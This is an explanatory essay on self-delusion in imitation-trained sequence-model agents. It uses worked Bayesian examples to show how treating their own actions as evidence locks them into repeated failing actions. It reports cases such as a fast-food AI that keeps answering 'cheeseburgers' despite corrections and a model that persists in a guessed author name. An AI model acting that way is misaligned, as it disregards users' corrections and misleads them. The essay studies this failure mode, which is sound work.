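# Delusions in sequence-model agents and the repeated failing actions they can cause

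## Sequence models that act, and how they get stuck

A sequence model is a program that gives the probability of the next symbol from the symbols before it. A language model is a sequence model whose symbols are pieces of text. Engineers turn such a model into an agent by adding a program that picks a likely next action from the model's predictions, performs it, and feeds the result back to the model. These agents sometimes repeat a failing action until their time runs out. One proposed cause is self-delusion, in which the model treats its own past actions as evidence about facts it cannot see, so acting on a guess makes it more confident that the guess is right. How much of the repetition this explains is an open question.

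*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, sets out the theory of self-delusion. It opens with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food AI. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI says cheeseburgers. The customer objects that it is tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI says cheeseburgers again. The customer corrects it a second time and it agrees, but when the customer asks a third time, it still says cheeseburgers.

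### From predicting to acting

A sequence model only outputs probabilities, and it acts through a surrounding program called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the tool request and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

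In general terms, the tool request is an action, written a, and the result is an observation, written o. After t rounds the agent draws its next action from the distribution

P(aₜ₊₁ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ).

To draw, or sample, an action means to choose one at random according to the actions' probabilities, so an action with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start until success, failure or a limit on the number of steps. The symbols in the formula don't have to be words. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) describes agent and environment as two systems that exchange symbols, and game moves or motor commands fit that description as well as words do.

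The agent's output becomes part of its input. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which Bolin explains lets the server reuse earlier computation. A failed command therefore stays in the context, next to its error message, at least until the harness replaces an overlong prompt with a shorter version. The transcript labels which items came from the model and which came from a tool, but the labels are only more symbols in the sequence. As Ortega and colleagues point out, nothing in a plain sequence predictor's architecture separates actions from observations, so any difference in how it treats them has to come from training.

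### What the expert knew

The model learns these probabilities from recorded behaviour. A person or program, called the expert, performs a task many times. The designers record the actions and observations, then train the model to predict what comes next. The expert may be a driver or somebody guiding a robot arm; for a language model, it is the many people who wrote the training text. Training only on such records is called offline training. Its standard form is behaviour cloning, which trains the model to output whatever action the expert took in each recorded situation. This is attractive because nobody has to define a reward and run a resource-intensive search for behaviour that maximises it.

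Experts usually act on facts that the record leaves out. For example, a taxi driver turns left because the passenger named an address, but the recording contains only the road and the steering wheel. A fact that guided the expert but that the agent does not see is called a hidden variable, written θ. For written text, Ortega and colleagues give the writer's intention and emotional state as examples, and they allow that θ may be something nobody has thought of.

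The model doesn't need to be told that θ exists, because actions provide evidence about it. A taxi that has taken two turns towards the airport will probably take a third, and a model that predicts taxis well has to reflect this in its probabilities. Such a model's "belief" about θ can mean just the probability of θ that its predictions imply, and this sense of the word is enough for the theory.

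### Counting evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a belief on something observed. Suppose a taxi is bound for either the airport or the station, with equal probability. Drivers going to the airport take the ring road 80% of the time, and drivers going to the station take it 20% of the time. An onlooker sees the taxi take the ring road. Writing x for what the onlooker saw, the rule is

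P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(x | θ′) P(θ′),

where the sum runs over every possible destination θ′. For the airport this comes to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. The onlooker's belief in the airport has risen from 50% to 80%.

The same update is simpler in odds, which start at 1 to 1 for an airport trip. The driver is four times as likely to take the ring road if the taxi is going to the airport (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds become 4 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds and is measured in nats. Even odds are 0 nats, and the ring road adds ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the driver then makes a second choice that is also four times as likely on an airport trip, and the two choices are independent given the destination, that adds another 1.39 nats. The total is 2.77 nats, which means odds of 16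 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

A belief expressed in log-odds can be tracked through a long episode as a running total. Log-odds also show differences between near-certain beliefs that are hard to see in percentages. A belief of 99% has log-odds of about 4.6 nats and a belief of 99.99% has about 9.2, so the second needs twice as much contrary evidence to bring it back to even odds.

### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

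The onlooker's calculation assumes that the driver knew the destination and chose the road because of it. Without that assumption, the choice of road is no evidence of the destination.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and, shortly afterwards, causes a storm. A low reading is therefore a good reason to expect a storm, although barometers do not cause storms. But if someone pushes down the needle of a needle barometer by hand, the low reading does not help predict a storm, because the hand caused it rather than the air pressure.

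Using the reading as a forecast is conditioning, which means updating on an event as something observed, so that we also learn about its causes. Pushing the needle is an intervention, written do(a), which cuts the link between an event and its usual causes but leaves the links to its effects in place. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, give an example. Half of all animals have raised blood levels of a substance P, which always raises the levels of two others, H and X, and X always raises a fourth, S. Anyone who finds H raised can infer that P is raised too, and therefore that S is certainly raised. Injecting H reveals nothing about P, so the chance that S is raised stays at 50%. In four experiments, Waldmann and Hagmayer found that people predict differently in the two situations, even when they have learned about the system only by watching it.

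An agent's own actions are not evidence about θ, though their results may be. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses the model to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to her evidence, since they only reflect the model's existing assumptions. But suppose the source of the real data produces its next batch in response to her simulation. She now needs the simulation to interpret that batch, so she has to keep it and treat it as something she set. An agent is in the same position at every step, because it can interpret the results of its actions only by taking those actions into account.

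A model trained to predict experts does not make this distinction by default. If it drives the taxi without being told the destination, it takes the ring road with probability one half, the average over both kinds of trip. If it then conditions on that turn as though a driver who knew the destination had made it, its odds that the destination is the airport rise to 4 to 1, even though it has received no new evidence about the destination. This false belief is called self-delusion, or auto-suggestive delusion.

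*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the gap between expert and imitator. It compares the expert's action probabilities, given the hidden fact, with the imitator's probabilities without it, and averages the logarithm of their ratio over the expert's actions. For an airport run, where the expert's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the imitator's are both 0.5, the result is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. The paper calls this quantity "delusion", but the name is slightly too strong, because the quantity measures how much the expert relied on something the imitator lacks. A false belief requires that reliance, but it also depends on what the model infers after it acts.

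### What counts as getting stuck

Self-delusion concerns what a model's predictions imply, while the failure that people notice is a behaviour called a persistent loop. A loop is a repeated action or series of actions that brings no progress. It is persistent if the agent does not recover before the episode ends.

*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) shows two clear cases of an agent getting stuck. The agent is a sequence model that predicts actions from past states, actions and rewards, with an added memory from which it retrieves parts of earlier episodes. It was tested in Dark-Room, a 10×10 grid where the agent must find a goal square it cannot see. In two failed attempts, the agent repeats its movements and does not recover. In one, it travels from square (0, 2) to square (0, 4), returns, and makes the same trip again. In the other, it steps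 back and forth between (3, 9) and (4, 9).

An agent can be right to repeat an action, as when it retries a download over a poor connection until the file arrives, or runs the same test after every change to a program. The third mark depends partly on the step limit the designer chooses. An agent that would break out of its loop after 60 steps is in a persistent loop if the limit is 50, but has recovered if the limit is 100. Counting loops also requires a loop-detection rule, which sets how many repeats make a loop and how similar they must be.

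Schmied and colleagues call the two cases "delusions" and cite the DeepMind report for the word. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for planners that pursue impossible targets made up by their own models.) But they identify the delusions from the path the agent took, which is weak evidence of what it believed. Their paper also reports that the agent tended to copy when its memory supplied only passages very similar to the current situation during training, and that they filtered out near-duplicates to prevent this. An agent that copies its earlier moves could follow the same path across the grid without any mistaken belief about where the goal is.

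It is easy to build an agent that gets stuck in a loop without having a false belief. Suppose an agent sees only the square it stands on and follows a fixed rule to go right on square A and left on square B, which is immediately to the right of A. It will move back and forth between A and B until the episode ends. It keeps no record of its actions, so it cannot be treating them as evidence.

A model can also have a delusion without repeating an action, as in an example from Ortega and colleagues. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the model has learned from an expert who always knew which to open. Acting alone, the model picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty, based on its own choice, that the box holds the prize. This belief is unfounded and false half the time, but it can't cause repetition because the episode consists of a single action.

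Their report is about such unfounded inferences in general. Repetition is the symptom in one experiment, where a model imitates an expert at a gambling machine with five arms. The report shows three runs of the model that conditions on its own choices, and in these the model tends to go back to arms it has already pulled. It ends up favouring a wrong arm in two of the runs. In the third it settles on the best arm, so the repetition does no harm.

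Even the fast-food conversation is a less clear case than it looks. Ortega and colleagues attribute it to the model conditioning on its own sentences, and they expect such absurd exchanges where observations give little information about the hidden fact. But each time the customer repeats the question, the AI's earlier statements are evenly split between cheeseburgers and tacos, and every correction from the customer favours tacos. If the model gave all these lines similar weight, together they would favour tacos. To answer cheeseburgers a third time, the model must either give the corrections very little weight or have started with a strong leaning towards cheeseburgers that came from its training, not from its own words.

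## How an agent's own action becomes false evidence

In what Ortega and colleagues call the prize-or-frog problem, an agent chooses between a box with a prize and a box with a frog. This is about the smallest problem in which self-delusion can arise, since it needs only a hidden fact, an action and a result. The model learns from records that show which box an expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

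### Predicting the expert

Let θ be the number of the box that holds the prize, a the number of the opened box, and o its contents. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2. The expert always opens the box that holds the prize, so P(a | θ) is 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise. P(o = prize | θ, a) is also 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise.

Before the expert moves, a model that cannot see θ gives each box the probability

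P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Suppose the expert opens box 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1,

and therefore P(prize | a = 1) = 1. Both answers are right. In a thousand recorded episodes the expert opens each box about 500 times and finds a prize every time. A model can learn this pattern from the records without any notion of θ.

When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it draws from P(a), which amounts to tossing a coin. If it draws box 1, its context contains the same symbol as when the expert opened box 1, so the same calculation gives P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1 and P(prize | a = 1) = 1. If it draws box 2, it likewise assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 2. Whichever box it draws, the model predicts the prize with certainty, but it will find a frog half the time.

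### The same choice as an intervention

The expert's choice depended on θ and the coin toss did not. To calculate with do(a), replace P(a | θ) by a probability Q(a) that is the same for every θ. It then cancels:

P(θ | do(a)) = Q(a) P(θ) / Σ Q(a) P(θ′) = P(θ) = 1/2.

The prediction for box 1 becomes

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

What the agent finds still depends on which box it opens, but its choice of box is not evidence of where the prize was beforehand.

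| | Expert chooses | Agent chooses and conditions on a | Agent chooses and uses do(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening box 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Belief that the opened box has the prize | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Predicted chance of finding the prize | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Actual chance of finding the prize | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This correction requires knowing what caused what. If a conjurer waited until somebody picked a box and then slipped the prize into it, the records would look exactly the same, with the prize in every chosen box, and more records wouldn't help distinguish the two cases. But here the choice determines the location, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ | a) and the model's certainty is justified. Ortega and colleagues make the same point by reversing the order of θ and a.

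Once the agent has also seen a result, its two possible beliefs about θ are

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) **P(a | θ)** P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) **P(a | θ′)** P(o | θ′, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a).

Conditioning on the agent's action includes the factor P(a | θ) as evidence, where P(a | θ) is the probability that an informed expert would have done what the agent did. Intervening on the action leaves this factor out but is otherwise the same.

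If the agent opens a box and finds the frog, the first formula gives 0/0, because a perfect expert's records contain no frogs. To compare the two calculations, suppose instead that the expert opens the right box 90% of the time and that the agent gets only a glimpse inside. A prize looks like a prize in 70% of glimpses, and a frog looks like a prize in 30%. The agent opens box 1 at random and sees something that looks like a frog. Under do(a), the odds that box 1 holds the prize are 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. Conditioning on the action multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 27 to 7, or 79%, so the agent thinks its choice was probably right even though it has just seen evidence against it.

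### Longer episodes and the Bayesian control rule

In an episode of many rounds, the correct way to choose is to draw the next action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ).

For a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout, this equals

Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ).

The first factor is what the expert would do next if θ were true. The second is the agent's belief in θ, which is proportional to P(θ) times the probability of each observation given θ and everything before it. In log-odds, only observations add to the running total. Actions stay in the formula because the same observation can be different evidence about θ after different actions.

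Ortega and Braun developed this rule between 2008 and 2010 for a problem in control engineering, more than a decade before the language agents to which people now apply it. A designer knows a set of possible environments and has a good controller for each, but does not know which environment the agent will face. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) looked for the single agent that deviates least, on average, from the right controller. The answer is a weighted mixture of the controllers. If the designer treats actions as ordinary data, both actions and observations change the weights, but if the designer treats past actions as interventions, only observations do. They named the second version the Bayesian control rule.

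The two versions behaved differently in a small simulation that Ortega and Braun ran in 2009. One controller outputs a 1 with probability 0.9 and expects to observe a 1 with probability 0.6, and the other has the same probabilities for 0. The agent that updated on its own actions settled on the right controller in some runs and the wrong one in others, while the agent that followed the control rule always reached the right one. The first agent could go wrong because each action shifted its log-odds between the two controllers by ln 9 (about 2.20 nats), more than five times the shift from each observation, which was ln 1.5 (about 0.41 nats).

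The control rule is a form of Thompson sampling, a method that the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933 for testing two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. As Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, recount, Thompson suggested that if the current probability that one drug is better is P, then a share P of the next patients should get it. The general procedure has three steps:

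1. Draw a hypothesis θ at random, according to current beliefs.
2. Take the action that an expert would take if that hypothesis were true.
3. Update the beliefs on the result, and only on the result.

The first two steps produce each action with probability Σ P(a | θ) P(θ), as the control rule prescribes. A self-deluding agent goes wrong in the third step, when it treats its action as evidence for the hypothesis it acted on, even though it drew that hypothesis by chance. Ortega and Braun explain that an agent can learn from observations because they may surprise it, but leaves its actions out of the evidence because its own choices cannot surprise it.

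Avoiding self-delusion doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn quickly, or at all. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, proved that the rule finds the right controller among finitely many candidates if two conditions hold. First, the evidence that a given policy produces must not vary too much from run to run. Second, if the right controller's behaviour could never disprove a hypothesis, that hypothesis must recommend the same actions as the right controller. Without such conditions, the rule can fail to find the right controller.

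The control rule can also be extremely slow. In an example from Ortega and Braun, one environment gives a reward only after k presses of button A in a row, another only after k presses of button B, and any wrong press sends the agent back to the start. No observation distinguishes the two environments before the first reward, so the control rule keeps choosing a button at random and needs about 2ᵏ presses. For k = 10 that is roughly a thousand, whereas a planner could press A ten times and then, if necessary, B ten times. An agent that conditioned on its first press would keep pressing the same button and get the reward in half of all episodes, but only by wrongly treating its own choice as evidence about the environment. As a better fix, Ortega and Braun suggest acting on one drawn hypothesis for several steps before drawing another.

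### Words the model wrote itself

For a language model, the text it generates is the action and the text that others supply is the observation. Ortega and colleagues consider a four-word sequence in which a user writes x₁, the model writes x₂, the user writes x₃, and the model must predict x₄. Here θ is whatever the user knows and the model does not. An ordinary language model behaves as though its belief about θ were proportional to

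P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) **P(x₂ | θ, x₁)** P(x₁ | θ) P(θ).

The factor in bold should not be there. It would be evidence if an informed person had written x₂, but the model wrote it.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* gives a more realistic example. Someone asks a language model about a research paper, and the model guesses that the author is "Maxwell". Its context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who wrote such statements in the training text usually knew who the author was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

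Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the model starts with five equally likely candidates, and human writers name the correct author 95% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other four. The model's belief in Maxwell should stay at 20% after it writes "Maxwell". If it conditions on the name, the belief rises to 95%, which is (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.0125).

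### What the argument assumes

The argument that an imitator will delude itself rests on four premises:

1. The expert acted on a hidden variable that also affects the results.
2. The agent cannot see that variable.
3. The agent reads its own actions as it read the expert's.
4. Observations do not quickly reveal the variable.

**The expert acted on a hidden variable.** Many experts act only on what the record contains. Given the history, the probability of their action is then the same for every θ, so it cancels out of the posterior. Ortega and colleagues accept that plain prediction works when the record shows the full state of the task and the expert follows a fixed policy.

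A hidden variable does no harm if it influences only the expert's actions. Suppose a model trained on detective stories has written, more or less by chance, that the butler was seen near the library. It should continue as though the author had the butler in mind, because there is no fact about the murderer for it to get wrong, and conditioning on its own words keeps the story consistent. A research paper is different, because what the model writes can turn out to be wrong when checked against a library catalogue. Ortega and colleagues include the writer's intentions among possible hidden variables, but an intention causes self-delusion only if it is tied to something in the world that the agent's later observations depend on.

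Some recorded experts were also guessing, which weakens the effect of the agent's own action on its beliefs. If half the people in the prize-or-frog records knew where the prize was and half picked at random, 75% of the recorded choices would be correct. The agent's own pick would then raise its belief that it chose correctly to 75% rather than 100%. Internet text surely contains many guesses too, so the effect should be weaker for language models, but how much weaker is unknown.

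The obvious remedy is to show the agent the information it is missing. If the taxi model gets the passenger's address, conditioning and intervening give identical predictions, because P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)). This works when the designers know what is missing and can supply it every time the agent runs, but often they can't. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* describes a stock trader who relies on intuition or private data and always profits. The records show only purchases and sales, each followed by a profit, so the model expects to profit from any trade it makes. The designers can't correct this by adding the trader's intuition to the records, because there is no way to record it.

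**The agent treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence as the expert's.** This is the most doubtful premise for current language agents. It is reasonable for a model trained only on informed experts, because its training data contained no uninformed actions. But companies also train their models on the models' own attempts. A model trained on its own failed guesses can learn that they carry little information, and it can recognise them by the labels in a transcript.

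Researchers disagree about how far such training removes the problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* argues that further training on a model's own outputs reduces self-delusion, and lists training on human ratings among the methods that may do this. In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, the philosopher Andreea Esanu argues that human feedback narrows the gap between the conditions of training and use but does not address the confusion of actions with observations. Her argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, and the experiments supporting the other view used small models playing simple games, so neither settles the question for a large language model that runs tools.

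An agent's false certainty persists when observations do not quickly reveal the variable, but in most environments they do. In the original prize-or-frog problem, the false certainty lasts only until the lid comes off. Ortega and colleagues say that the two posteriors barely differ when observations are informative enough, and that self-delusion may not matter much in many practical domains. They expect trouble where the observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect better ones.

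A frog-like glimpse into the box provides ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 nats, of evidence against the agent's choice, but the choice itself falsely adds 2.20 nats in its favour. Three such glimpses would outweigh one choice, provided the agent made no further choices in the meantime. Software agents get both conclusive and weak evidence. A "No such file" error settles whether a file is there, but a request that times out is compatible with almost any explanation of the failure.

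### Why a better predictor has the same problem

Ortega and colleagues conclude that the bias remains however expressive the model is and however much data it gets. In the prize-or-frog records, every choice leads to a prize, so a larger model or more episodes would only help the model learn that pattern more exactly. Even a dataset that contained every possible sequence would not remove the bias, because the expert's hidden knowledge would still have shaped how often each sequence occurs. The model correctly predicts what follows when an expert opens box 1, but that prediction doesn't apply when the agent has opened box 1 by chance.

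A more capable model can be more prone to this delusion. A model can mistake its own turns for evidence of a taxi's destination only if it has learned that one turn helps predict the next. A model too weak to learn this would not make the mistake, but it would also drive poorly.

Self-delusion is different from exposure bias, a better-known problem. According to Esanu, people usually equate the two. Exposure bias arises because a language model trains on text written by people but then has to continue its own text, so small errors lead it to text unlike its training data and accumulate. A model that predicted perfectly would make no such errors, but in the prize-or-frog problem the model predicts perfectly from the start and still deludes itself.

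It would help to train the model on choices made by somebody who did not know where the prize was, along with what they found. Half of those episodes would end with a frog instead of the prize. The results are essential. If developers add a model's text to the next training set without marking which statements turned out false, Ortega and colleagues expect the new model to confirm the old one's mistakes.

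Standard reinforcement learning avoids self-delusion because it does not model why an action occurs. An action only selects which distribution the next result comes from, so the factor P(a | θ) never enters the calculation and the agent arrives at the second posterior, which is correct. Ortega and Braun explain why decision theorists can use an ordinary conditional probability here and still get the right answer. A decision-maker who has settled on a policy gives it probability 1, and conditioning on something that was certain to happen gives the same result as intervening to make it happen.

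A reinforcement learner that opens the boxes itself soon finds that each holds the prize about half the time. If it had only the expert's records, in which every opened box contains the prize, it would overrate both boxes.

### Asking for success

A related mistake comes from a popular way of getting good behaviour out of records of mixed quality. The designer trains a model to predict each action from the history and the episode's final score, then runs the agent by entering a high score and letting the model predict what comes next. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021, works like this. The scores in the training records were observed, but the score entered at run time is only the one the designer wants. Ortega and colleagues point out that setting the goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about θ.

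*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling example to show how conditioning on success can make a model choose bad gambles. The records contain three actions in equal numbers. One always gives a reward of 1, another is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is a gamble that never gives exactly 1. Among the episodes that ended with a reward of 1, two thirds came from the safe action and one third from the first gamble. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, averaging 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17. More data would not change this. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on the task, it averaged −0.02. Their own method reached the maximum of 1 by grouping episodes in a way that luck doesn't affect and conditioning on each group's average score. In a task without chance,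 conditioning on success works much better, because actions that succeeded once will succeed again.

Conditioning on success can also make a model mispredict its own later moves. In a card game from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win half the games they start with a heart and a quarter of those they start with a diamond, so two thirds of the winners began with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore also begins with a heart two thirds of the time. If it began with a diamond, it would be certain to win, because every winner who began that way played two more diamonds and the model would do the same. But it chooses its first move as though a random player would make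 the rest.

The damage is limited. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate below that of the policy that produced the records. When it fails, it changes the policy too little. If two levers succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the records contain equal numbers of each, conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the possible gain.

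The gambling example fits this result despite the negative average reward. The chance of getting a reward of exactly 1 rises from 1/2 in the records to 5/6 for the conditioned model. The average is still negative because the condition "a reward of exactly 1" does not depend on how much the agent loses when it misses.

Russo's proof assumes that the learner sees everything the recorded policy based its actions on. That assumption fails if the policy used a variable hidden from the learner. In the prize-or-frog records, every episode is a success, so conditioning on success excludes none of them. The model still picks a box at random and finds the prize half the time, although the expert it learned from always found it.

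## Why the false belief can last until the episode ends

In the prize-or-frog problem, the agent's false certainty ends when it sees what is in the box. A false belief can cause a persistent loop only if it lasts through many observations. Ortega and colleagues show how this can happen in a game with a five-armed gambling machine, where each result is only weak evidence.

### Twenty rounds with five arms

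The best arm, whose number is θ, gives a reward 75% of the time, and the others do so 25% of the time. Each arm is equally likely to be the best. The expert knows θ, but in every round it pulls the best arm with probability only 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1, whatever happened before. The agent knows all these probabilities but not θ. It draws each action from its prediction of what the expert would do next.

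Ortega and colleagues published three runs each of an agent that conditions on its own past actions and an agent that treats them as interventions. Arm 1 is the best arm in all six runs.

| Past actions treated as | Arms pulled in rounds 1 to 20 |
|---|---|
| Evidence, run 1 | 34333 33333 33333 33333 |
| Evidence, run 2 | 21212 11111 11111 11111 |
| Evidence, run 3 | 55222 25241 22222 22225 |
| Interventions, run 1 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
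| Interventions, run 2 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| Interventions, run 3 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

In the first of the two runs where the conditioning agent settled on a wrong arm, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. The intervening agent tried at least four arms in each run and then moved to the best one, arm 1. Over the last five rounds of its three runs, it pulled arm 1 in 14 of 15 rounds, while the conditioning agent did so in 5 of 15. Three runs are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but the game is simple enough to calculate why the conditioning agent can settle on a wrong arm.

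### How a losing pull strengthens the belief

The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if that arm is the best one (0.6 against 0.1). An agent that conditions on its own actions therefore multiplies its odds for an arm, compared with any other arm, by 6 each time it pulls that arm. A loss is three times as likely from a wrong arm as from the best one (0.75 against 0.25), so it divides the odds by 3, and the pull and the loss together double them. A single losing pull raises the agent's belief that the arm is best from 20% to 33%, when it should lower it to about 8%.

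In the first run, the agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times, with 14 losses and 5 payouts. The results alone favour arm 1 over arm 3 by 3⁹, or 19,683 to 1. But the agent also multiplied its odds for arm 3 by 6 with each pull, so it finished with odds of about 31 billion to 1 in favour of arm 3.

In the third run, a good result did little to correct the agent's false belief. The agent happened to pull arm 1 in round 10 and got a reward, which lowered its odds for arm 2 over arm 1 from 2,592:1 to 144:1. It then went back to arm 2, even though the results so far, taken alone, gave odds of 9:1 in favour of arm 1.

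Whether a false belief tends to grow or fade depends on the average change in its log-odds per round. Suppose the agent is nearly sure that arm w is the best, when the best is really r. The agent then plays as the expert would if w were the best. This table gives the change in the log-odds of w over r, in nats, for everything that can happen in a round.

| Event | Probability | Change from the choice | Change from the result | Total |
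|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls w and loses | 0.45 | +1.79 | −1.10 | +0.69 |
| Pulls w and wins | 0.15 | +1.79 | +1.10 | +2.89 |
| Pulls r and wins | 0.075 | −1.79 | −1.10 | −2.89 |
| Pulls r and loses | 0.025 | −1.79 | +1.10 | −0.69 |
| Pulls another arm | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each total by its probability gives an average of +0.51 nats per round. For other versions of the game, let p be the probability that the expert pulls the best arm, q the probability that it pulls any particular other arm, and s the reliability of the feedback, meaning that the best arm pays with probability s and the others with probability 1 − s. The average change is then

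(p − q) ln(p/q) − (p + q)(2s − 1) ln(s/(1 − s)).

The first term is the false evidence from the agent's choices. The agent pulls w with probability p, which adds ln(p/q), and pulls r with probability q, which subtracts the same amount.

The second term is the real evidence from the results. Only pulls of w and r distinguish those two arms, and they make up a share p + q of the rounds. Each result from these pulls contributes evidence of size ln(s/(1 − s)). A share s of the results point the right way and 1 − s the wrong way, which leaves a net share of 2s − 1.

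With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and s = 0.75, the terms are about 0.90 and 0.38, and the difference is +0.51 nats. In this lock-in, each further round strengthens the false belief on average, so the agent is unlikely to abandon it. Ten rounds typically multiply the odds of the false belief by more than 150.

For an agent that treats its actions as interventions, only the second term applies, so its false belief weakens by 0.38 nats per round. At that rate, a false belief of 99% returns to even odds in about 12 rounds. In their work on the control rule, Ortega and Braun proved more generally that the results never favour a false hypothesis over the true one on average, whatever policy chooses the actions. This guarantee does not hold for an agent that also counts its own actions as evidence.

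### How reliable feedback has to be

The two terms are equal when s/(1 − s) = p/q, that is, when a result and a choice are equally strong evidence. In this game, the threshold is s = 6/7, or about 0.86. Above it, a losing pull lowers the agent's odds for the arm, and the false belief fades on average.

The threshold rises with the quality of the expert, because a better expert's actions are stronger evidence. If the expert pulled the best arm 90% of the time and each other arm 2.5% of the time, the feedback would have to be more than 97% reliable. If the expert pulled the best arm only 40% of the time and each other arm 15% of the time, the threshold would be 73%, so the original 75% feedback would be enough.

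A false belief can also outlast the episode without lock-in. Just above the threshold, at s = 0.86, it fades by only about 0.02 nats per round. At that rate, a belief of 99% would take about 240 rounds to return to even odds, compared with about 14 rounds at s = 0.90. In a 50-round episode, the agent at s = 0.86 would probably still be on the wrong arm at the end.

These are averages, and an agent can escape lock-in by luck if it pulls the best arm several times and wins, but it needs more luck the stronger its belief has grown. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied the same kind of game with various amounts of noise and found sharp transitions between recovery and failure. In a failing case, the agent kept pulling the arm it had happened to choose first, and after 2,000 rounds it did no better than the one-in-five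 success rate expected by chance with five arms. Swamy and colleagues explain that the agent becomes certain too quickly for bad results to make it switch arms.

### A competent expert in a made-up world

There is another way to see why the agent is so consistent. Suppose the payouts say nothing about which arm is best (s = 0.5). The agent draws its first action from P(a₁), its second from P(a₂ | a₁), and so on. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sequence:

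P(a₁) P(a₂ | a₁) … P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(a₁, …, aₜ) = Σ P(θ) P(a₁ | θ) … P(aₜ | θ).

The right-hand side describes a different procedure, in which the agent draws θ once and then plays every round as the expert would for that θ. Both procedures produce every sequence with the same probability, so nobody could tell from the actions which one the agent used. The agent therefore acts like an expert who takes a made-up θ to be the true one.

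Two rounds are enough to check this. An expert pulls the same arm twice with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. The conditioning agent is 60% sure of its first arm after pulling it, so it pulls that arm again with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, which is also 0.40. An intervening agent has learned nothing from its first pull, so it pulls the same arm again with probability 0.20.

Over twenty rounds, the conditioning agent pulls one arm about 12 times and each of the others about twice. The intervening agent pulls each arm about four times. On average the two pull the best arm equally often, because the conditioning agent's favourite is the best arm in one episode out of five. So when feedback is useless, self-delusion makes the agent repetitive but doesn't worsen its average performance. It hurts performance when feedback is useful but the agent's false evidence outweighs it.

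Thompson sampling draws a new θ in every round, whereas the conditioning agent in effect keeps its first draw.

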